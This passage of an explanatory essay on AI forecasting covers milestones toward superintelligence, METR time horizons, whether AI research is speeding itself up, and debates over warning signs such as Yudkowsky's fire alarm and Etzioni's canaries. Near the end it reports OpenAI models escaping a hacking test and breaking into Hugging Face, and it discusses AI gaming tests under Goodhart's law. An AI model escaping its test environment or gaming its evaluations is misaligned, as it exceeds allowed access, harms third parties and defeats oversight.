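Research speeds up much less than this, because it also needs computing power for experiments. In Kwa's model, research output is proportional to effective labour raised to a power of roughly 0.1 to 0.35. At 0.25, a hundredfold gain in labour makes research only about three times as productive (100^0.25 ≈ 3.2), unless developers also get more computing power.

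Kwa guessed that AI could do between a quarter and half of AI research in January 2026, and his median date for more than 99 percent is around 2032. He chose cautious assumptions, including that AI never takes over all of the work. He spent only about 15 hours on the model and described its inputs as educated guesses, so the date is less reliable than the overall pattern in the table.

### From an automated coder to superintelligence

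The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, divides the end of the process into milestones:

1. An automated coder can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff.
2. A superhuman AI researcher also matches the best human at "research taste", meaning the choice of directions and experiments and the ability to learn from the results. It makes human AI researchers unnecessary.
3. A superintelligent AI researcher is further ahead of the company's best human researcher than that person is ahead of the median one, by a factor of two.
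4. A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every mental task.
5. A superintelligence is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional, at virtually every mental task.

The time from the first milestone to the last depends largely on research taste. Once AI does all the coding, the company runs short of computing power for experiments, so it gains most by choosing better ones. Better taste leads to better AI, which has better taste, but new ideas also become harder to find. In the group's median case from December 2025, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20 percent longer than the one before if taste alone improved. In 38 percent of its simulations, the doublings became shorter. In the earlier model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling was about 30 percent shorter than the last.

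Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, put the chance of superintelligence within a year of an automated coder at 30 percent, and within three years at 60 percent. With his settings, the model's figures were 26 and 43 percent. He raised both mainly because the model leaves out automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland moved his median date for an automated coder from early 2032 to mid-2030, and Daniel Kokotajlo moved his from late 2029 to mid-2028. Both also moved their dates for top-expert-dominating AI about a year and a half earlier, so the interval between the two milestones stayed roughly the same.

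In a later update, the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly closer again but found a somewhat slower takeoff. Its earlier model had left out the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from a better algorithm. The third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, suspected that the model left out other steps too, and in a quarter of his simulations he set a minimum of six months for getting from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI. All these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

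The group's favourite way of predicting when the automated coder will arrive uses the formula for lead time. It starts from "uplift", which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2, a gain of 1 over working without AI. He thought this gain was doubling every five months and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, a gain of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

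This result depends heavily on the starting point. A METR experiment found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. From there, the gain would have to double almost nine times, which would take about 44 months.

### METR's time horizons

Researchers can measure time horizons directly. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. In April 2026, with newer models included, Kokotajlo estimated a doubling time of four months and Lifland estimated four and a half.

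GPT-4, which could already interpret most everyday requests, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. Three years after its release, METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, which is at least eight doublings. Measured in either doublings or years, everyday speaker modelling therefore appeared well before transformative AI, which has yet to arrive.

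Extrapolating forwards is harder. Going from 16 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes seven doublings, or 20 months at the faster of METR's two rates and 45 months at the slower one. Nobody knows whether a year is the right target. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder needed, measured at an 80 percent success rate, from three years to one. This change alone removed about six months from his forecast.

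METR's tasks have also become too short for the best models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to create because METR has to pay skilled people to complete them for comparison. Forecasters could therefore be unable to tell whether the trend is speeding up or slowing down when they most need to know.

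Kwa thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to support a precise forecast. He points out that changing one assumption in the AI Futures Project's original model, about whether longer horizons become easier to extend, can move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This is partly why the group also began using uplift and company revenue. All three methods gave similar dates. The forecasters found this encouraging, but they had chosen the inputs themselves and admitted that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

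### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

The shortest intervals depend on AI accelerating its own development, and companies have begun to report how much of that work AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervised the work. Even if this 26 percent took no human time, the research would be at most 1.35 times as fast.

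Employees report larger effects. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite a METR survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and a multiple of about 4 from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. They find these numbers hard to interpret but think the upward trend is clear. If research as a whole had become four times as fast, models should have improved faster than before, but the Epoch Capabilities Index rose at about its usual rate in the year to September 2026.

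Cunningham and colleagues also calculated whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Their calculation, with the steps written out for one year's worth of progress, goes roughly like this:

1. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while research effort has also tripled. To keep up the same pace after another tripling in efficiency, developers need about three times as much research effort.
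2. A tripling in efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch index by about seven points.
3. Since the launch of coding agents, which write and run programs largely by themselves, each extra point has made AI research about 9 percent more productive. Seven points therefore give a little less than twice the research effort.
4. Developers need three times the effort and AI supplies less than twice, so without more people and chips, progress would slow down.

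Acceleration would become self-sustaining if each point made research at least 15 percent more productive. The estimate is 9 percent, but Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure has been rising and don't rule out that it will soon reach 15 percent. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), called the calibration very loose and a first draft.

A different published estimate would reverse the calculation's result. In one estimate they list, AI development as a whole becomes ten times as efficient each year instead of three times. If research effort still only triples, the same formula lowers the threshold from 15 to about 7 percent, and the feedback is already strong enough. Other estimates put efficiency growth below threefold, which would raise the threshold. So the calculation is only weak evidence that self-sustaining acceleration hasn't begun.

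Acceleration could also begin and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI learns to do one of them with almost none. The computing power needed for training falls by about half, then stops falling unless AI can improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues think such growth spurts are likely, because AI will be better at improving some parts of training than others. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that, across research as a whole, adding agents and computing power brings more waste and repetition, so progress will look more linear than exponential.

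A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still shorten the interval, for example by doubling the usual progress in a year. Companies are adding chips and researchers, and better AI helps them pay for both, although the acceleration would stop once the money ran out.

### Whether automated research is enough

Even fully automated AI research might not lead quickly to superintelligence. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI becomes good at what it can practise, and that AI companies can't give it practice at most of the things people do. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed expects that an isolated AI improving itself against tests would get excellent scores without getting much better at the work the tests are supposed to represent.

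The argument depends on the difference between text about a task and a record of the task. A programmer's finished code is itself the work, so a model can learn programming from it. But books about negotiation mostly describe it or give advice, and they leave out most of what the negotiators did and how each step turned out. Reed compares training on such books to learning chess from commentary instead of games.

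One reply is that automated researchers could find methods that learn more from less data. Reed answers that this won't help if the relevant data doesn't exist. Another reply is that these researchers could simulate the missing practice, but they would need to know whether the simulation was right. Tests can mislead, and Reed gives the example of a benchmark on which human maintainers would reject almost half of the programming solutions that automatic graders accept. Some information doesn't exist in advance, such as which of several new products customers will prefer.

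The most serious reply is that AI might learn new jobs by doing them, as people do. Reed doubts that researchers could develop a method for this without a wide range of real problems to test it on. That is plausible, but they would need only enough variety to tell a good method from a bad one, not problems from every occupation. A company could also run many copies of the same AI in different jobs and combine what they learned, which human apprentices can't do. Real practice would still take time, but perhaps much less than a human career.

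Reed's argument fits the history of speaker modelling quite well. Much of the text on the internet consists of people talking to each other. These conversations record people doing everyday speaker modelling, so models had an enormous amount of practice material. If Reed is right, the last abilities to appear will be those that leave few records, however easy people find them.

Cunningham and colleagues allow for this possibility by separating narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. In their model, the narrow abilities can accelerate while the broad ones don't. Automated research would then be a poor sign that transformative AI was near, because most of the interval might still lie ahead.

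### Forecasters' own intervals

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed experts on how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that it would come within two years and a 75 percent chance that it would come within thirty. The experts answered before modern language models existed, so they couldn't take account of how much AI now helps with its own development.

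Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, has separate questions on when a weaker and a stronger form of general AI will arrive. In July 2026 the forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", each with close to two thousand forecasters. The dates are a little over four years apart, but that isn't exactly a forecast of the interval. Different people may have answered the two questions, and someone who expects both soon may expect a much shorter gap than someone who expects both late.

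| Forecaster | From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
| Davidson | AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI that could do all of them | 50% within 3 years |
| Davidson | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Probably less than 1 year |
| Lifland | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 |
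| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" | About 4 years between the dates |

The intervals differ partly because they start at different points. On Davidson's central estimates, an ability that appears when AI can do a fifth of cognitive tasks comes three to four years before superintelligence, while the last human ability to appear in machines comes less than a year before it. None of these forecasters measured from a specific ability such as speaker modelling, so anyone applying their intervals to one has to decide first how much else machines will be able to do when it appears.

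## What an observed ability tells a forecaster

A forecaster who doesn't know an ability's lead time can still treat the ability as evidence. When machines acquire it, she can estimate how much more likely she was to see this if the singularity is near than if it is far off. She can then use Bayes' rule to update her probability that the singularity is near.

### Presence and absence

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance that the singularity will come within three years. She thinks machines would already have the ability in 90 percent of cases if it does, and in 30 percent if it doesn't. Imagine 1,000 possible worlds. The singularity is near in 100 of them, and machines have the ability in 90 of those. It is further off in the other 900, and machines have the ability in 270 of those. Once she sees the ability, only those 360 worlds remain possible. The singularity is near in 90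 of them, so her probability rises to 25 percent.

An ability that really is late would seldom appear when the singularity is far off. If machines have the ability in only 3 percent of the 900 distant worlds (27 worlds) instead of 30 percent, seeing it raises her probability to 77 percent (90 out of 117).

The result depends heavily on a number that nobody can measure, because there are no past singularities to measure it from. Two forecasters who start at 10 percent and see the same ability can correctly calculate 25 and 77 percent if they assume different values for that number.

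Several abilities together may also be weaker evidence than they seem. If two abilities were independent and each had the 90 and 30 percent figures, seeing both would raise the forecaster's probability to 50 percent. But if a single advance in language models produced both, seeing the second would barely change her probability.

If an ability would appear only shortly before the singularity, its absence today should reassure a forecaster only slightly. Suppose the ability always appears exactly six months before the singularity, and she has spread a 10 percent probability of the singularity evenly over the next three years. If machines don't have the ability today, she can rule out the next six months, but her probability for the whole three years falls only to 8.5 percent. The table shows the same calculation for abilities that appear earlier.

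| How long before the singularity the ability appears | Chance of the singularity within three years if the ability is absent today |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 8.5% |
| 1 year | 6.9% |
| 2 years | 3.6% |
| 3 years | 0% |

The closer to the singularity an ability appears, the less a forecaster can learn from its absence. To be present today in 90 percent of the near worlds, the ability in the 77 percent example would have to appear about 2.7 years before the singularity. If it appeared only in the last six months, machines would have it today in just a sixth of those worlds.

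### Yudkowsky's fire alarm and Grace's reply

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that there will be no ability that everyone accepts as a sign that artificial general intelligence is near. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Seventy-five percent of students responded when alone, but only 10 percent did when seated with two actors who ignored the smoke.

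Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look frightened, so they stay calm and take each other's calm as a sign of safety. A fire alarm helps because everyone then knows that everyone else knows it is acceptable to leave. He thinks only a working artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, will serve as that kind of alarm for AI.

He cites historical cases in which even inventors misjudged how close they were to success. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Most other people know less than the leading project does, so they will be even more surprised.

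Yudkowsky also thinks researchers rely on the wrong signs when they say AGI is distant. They cite not knowing how to build it, the difficulty of their own work and how stupid their systems still seem. The first two will probably remain true for most researchers until AGI is very close, since work at the limit of the current tools is always difficult. He asked on Twitter how long it takes for something the whole field can barely do to become something one graduate can do in a week, and the most common answer was five years.

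At a conference where prominent researchers agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them for the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other said that programs, which then got 50 to 60 percent of Winograd schemas right, would not reach 80 or 90 percent.

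Both forecasts seem to have held. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that the forecast about Winograd schemas had a year left, so it expired around the end of 2018. The score of 90.1 percent came in November 2019, about a year too late to refute it. People also could not buy a robot by then that would reliably empty the dishwasher in an ordinary kitchen.

Yudkowsky cared more about the silence. He thought anyone who could rule out AGI for decades should be able to rule out many smaller things for two years. This is less convincing than it sounds, because locating a boundary is harder than recognising something far beyond it. Someone who can't name the lowest height that no athlete will jump next year can still be sure nobody will jump ten metres. But the researchers needed some reason to think AGI was that far beyond the boundary, and their difficulty in finding examples suggests they hadn't thought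 much about it.

A reader of the essay compared waiting for AGI to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected number of further rolls is always 20, even just before the last roll. Forecasters are in this position if AGI depends on a single unpredictable discovery, but they can predict its arrival better if it depends on many improvements that people can measure along the way.

Grace (2021) agreed with about half of the essay but disputed its account of fire alarms. She described a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment in which a participant surrounded by actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing. She thought alarms probably help mostly in other ways, by waking people who are asleep and by giving a nervous person something to point to besides her own sense of smell. In schools and dormitories, someone in authority also insists that everyone leave.

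Most of these effects come in degrees, so Grace expected concern about AI to build gradually as evidence accumulated and a few people risked embarrassment. She gave the example of the ozone layer. A few worried people had started investigating before 1976, when the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that certain chemicals were destroying it. Several countries then seem to have banned those chemicals, though no single event had convinced everyone.

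She also observed that people build fire alarms and agree in advance what to do when one rings. A government could likewise decide now what it will do when machines acquire a particular ability. Officials who make that decision years ahead don't look frightened, so they avoid the embarrassment that Yudkowsky worried about.

Grace's reply is persuasive about how people come to act, but it doesn't make any particular ability better evidence. She and Yudkowsky could agree that an ability raises the probability from 10 to 25 percent and still disagree about whether anyone would act on it.

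### Etzioni's canaries

Coal miners used to carry canaries because bad air would make the birds collapse before it harmed people. In early 2020 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, proposed similar warning signs in a magazine article, *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*. He thought fears of superintelligence were premature and wanted to replace speculation with something people could observe. He named four canaries:

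- **Framing learning problems.** A machine decides what it needs to learn, collects and labels the data, and learns from feedback. Etzioni thought people still did all of this for machines.
- **Self-driving cars** that drive as well as people do, including in unusual situations.
- **AI doctors** that can interview patients, consider complications and consult other doctors, as well as read medical images.
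- **Limited versions of the Turing test**, such as a substantive conversation on a rich topic. Etzioni had told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa replied that it didn't know.

He left out the full Turing test because he thought a machine that passed it would already be human-level AI. He also left out victories at games, arguing that the credit for AlphaGo belonged to the people who had framed the problem and designed the solution.

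*The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* welcomed the canaries as a practical middle path between seeing the danger as immediate and dismissing it. On LessWrong, *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* accepted that these abilities would be signs but rejected Etzioni's conclusion that once a canary collapsed, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. It argued that if the canaries show human-level AI is close, it would be too late to begin work that might take many years. It compared waiting to cutting the budget for pandemic preparation until an epidemic begins.

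John Etchemendy, a co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, thought that framing learning problems was the best of the canaries. But in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), he told Etzioni that a machine could pass a Turing test of any fixed length by tricks such as changing the subject. Etzioni answered that he meant a much more thorough test, beginning with a complete university entrance exam.

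In the same conversation, Etzioni said that if the canaries don't collapse, superintelligence is still hypothetical and "Decades, maybe even centuries out". The table above shows why this doesn't follow. If a canary collapses ten years before human-level AI, one that hasn't collapsed rules out human-level AI only for the next ten years. To rule it out for several decades, the canary would have to collapse several decades ahead, and then its collapse would not be the cause for alarm that Etzioni described.

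### Choosing signs from a map

Etzioni chose his canaries by judgement. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a method for choosing them:

1. Ask experts from several fields what current systems lack, and treat each missing ability as a milestone.
2. Have the experts draw a map, with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would allow progress on the second.
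3. Pick as canaries the milestones that have many outgoing arrows, or that block the only route to something important.

They advised against asking machine learning researchers directly for the milestones on the way to human-level AI. Those researchers know the limits of the methods they use, and psychologists know which human abilities they don't see in machines, so each group should answer questions about its own work.

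Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method using interviews with 25 experts, and drew the map themselves. They suggested three canaries. The first was the ability to form separate, abstract representations that a system can recombine, which they thought would support grammar and mathematics. The second was flexible memory, which would let a system keep learning and revise what it had learned. The third was the ability to use concepts that aren't visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

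The third ability includes part of speaker modelling, since a speaker's intention is never visible. On their map, this ability comes before reasoning about causes, which makes it an early milestone that helps produce later ones rather than one that comes last.

Each arrow is a claim that researchers can test, which is an advantage of the method. But the map had no timescales, and Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledged that one milestone might lead to the next too quickly for anyone to prepare. They warned that the map was uncertain and that publishing such maps could speed up AI development by showing researchers what to work on. They also recommended a low threshold for calling something a canary, because watching too many would be less harmful than missing an important one.

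### The canaries by 2026

One of Etzioni's canaries, or warning signs, has clearly appeared. By 2023 GPT-4 could hold a substantive conversation on many rich topics, and GPT-4.5 has since passed a five-minute Turing test. The best systems can now also solve a puzzle about a trophy and a suitcase.

Machines have partly learned to frame learning problems. Anthropic says Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research, under human supervision. But Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that people still choose the research goals and check the results. Choosing the goal was central to Etzioni's description, so his warning sign has only partly appeared.

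The other two probably haven't collapsed. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, who had led Tesla's work on autonomous driving, said that self-driving cars were "nowhere near done" and that few were in use. Driverless taxis existed by then, but Etzioni had said limited deployment wouldn't count. His standard for doctors is also much broader than answering medical questions well.

Machines became good at conversation more than three years ago, but human-level AI has not arrived. Their conversational ability may have been a false alarm, or it may have been an early sign of human-level AI, appearing several years ahead of it. Nobody can tell which until human-level AI arrives or much more time passes.

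If it was a warning, people made little use of the time it gave them. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported that safety researchers had predicted such incidents for years but were often dismissed as alarmist. Some experts had come to think that only a real accident would make governments act.

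The incident didn't settle how near the singularity was, either. Days after OpenAI disclosed it, chief executive Sam Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Riemer and Peter (2026) argued in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that he was wrong. In September, CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* described superintelligence as still hypothetical and gave the AI Futures Project's estimate that it could emerge in one to ten years. Yudkowsky's prediction that every sign would be open to dispute has held up well so far.

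Yudkowsky's prediction about embarrassment has held up less well. He expected the heads of major laboratories to keep publishing articles against such worries until the end. But Mother Jones' *Anthropic staffers sound the alarm—again—on AI catastrophe* (2026) reported that in July many industry leaders called for government action to manage the pace of development. This looks more like the gradual escalation that Grace expected. Yudkowsky allowed that the signs might become blatant very shortly before the end, so the change refutes his prediction only if the end is not near.

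Christiano has also changed his forecast in response to recent abilities. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he expects much faster progress within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. His evidence is closer to the process that would produce a singularity than evidence from conversation or driving.

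### Why earlier signs misled

Chess misled people because a machine could win by a narrower route than they expected. Forecasters can allow for this by asking how a machine acquired an ability as well as whether it did. In the earlier example, 90 percent of machines in the near worlds had the ability, compared with 30 percent in the distant worlds. Suppose that in the near worlds 45 percent got it by a general method and 45 percent by a narrow one, while in the distant worlds 3 percent used a general method and 27 percent a narrow one.

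| What the forecaster learns | Near worlds, out of 100 | Distant worlds, out of 900 | Chance that the singularity is near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines have the ability | 90 | 270 | 25% |
| They got it by a narrow method | 45 | 243 | 16% |
| They got it by a general method | 45 | 27 | 63% |

Yudkowsky writes that when Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that chess was easier than they had thought. He saw AlphaGo differently because its methods looked fairly general, but Etzioni treated AlphaGo's victory as an achievement of DeepMind's engineers. Even experts who know how a program works may disagree about which row of the table applies.

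Yudkowsky also describes a selection effect in the same essay. Suppose that 20 tasks all seem to require general intelligence, but 5 of them have a shortcut that nobody has noticed. Machines will probably do those 5 first, so the earliest successes are the weakest evidence of general intelligence. A forecaster who gives each success a 75 percent chance of being a real sign of it, because 15 of the 20 tasks do require it, will be wrong about nearly all the early ones.

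Winograd schemas misled people for a different reason. The test was easier than the ordinary common sense it stood for, so programs could do well on it and still lack much of that ability. One commenter on the LessWrong response preferred a Turing test run by an expert who knew how to stump machines, because developers can more easily target a fixed format with few kinds of problem.

The discussion also shows how quickly people's knowledge of a sign goes out of date. In early 2020, Etzioni cited Alexa's failure with the trophy as evidence. Another reader corrected him, reporting that GPT-2 had reached 71 percent on Winograd schemas, against about 92 percent for people. Both were behind the research. The best system had already passed 90 percent, so Alexa, a commercial assistant, was a poor guide to what the best systems could do.

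### What a useful sign requires

A sign is useful only if it can change what someone does. If preparing costs 5 percent of the loss it would prevent, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of that loss is above 5 percent. Someone who already puts the chance at 10 percent should prepare now, without waiting for a sign. If preparing costs 20 percent of the loss, the threshold rises to 20 percent, and a sign that raises this person's estimate from 10 to 25 percent would change the decision.

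The sign also has to come early enough for people to complete their response. Yudkowsky complained that nobody who proposed an alarm had argued convincingly for how much time it would leave and which projects should wait for it. A proposal that leaves out these details gives people a reason to delay without a plan for responding.

A forecaster also needs a good reason to think machines would seldom have the ability while the singularity is far off. The ability's role in causing the singularity would be a better reason than the task's apparent depth, which chess showed isn't enough. Automated AI research is the obvious candidate for such an ability, and researchers already watch for it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports what interviewees said would change their minds. Coding came up most often, in eight cases. One participant wanted to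 see 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, and another suggested watching for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. The largest productivity gain reported so far is about fourfold.

Outsiders may not see such a sign. Two interviewees mentioned that companies might keep their best models internal to gain an advantage in research. Suppose companies hide the ability half the time, whether or not the singularity is near. In the original example, seeing the ability still raises the probability from 10 to 25 percent, but not seeing it lowers the probability only to 6.7 percent, compared with 1.6 percent if companies hide nothing. Not seeing the ability would therefore be much more reassuring if outside inspectors had access to internal models.

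Finally, people need to agree on the test and how they will respond to each score before any machine passes it. Even with such a test, everyday speaker modelling would have been a poor alarm, because machines acquired it years before human-level AI. It would have been more useful as a sign that developers could begin studying how machines interpret instructions.
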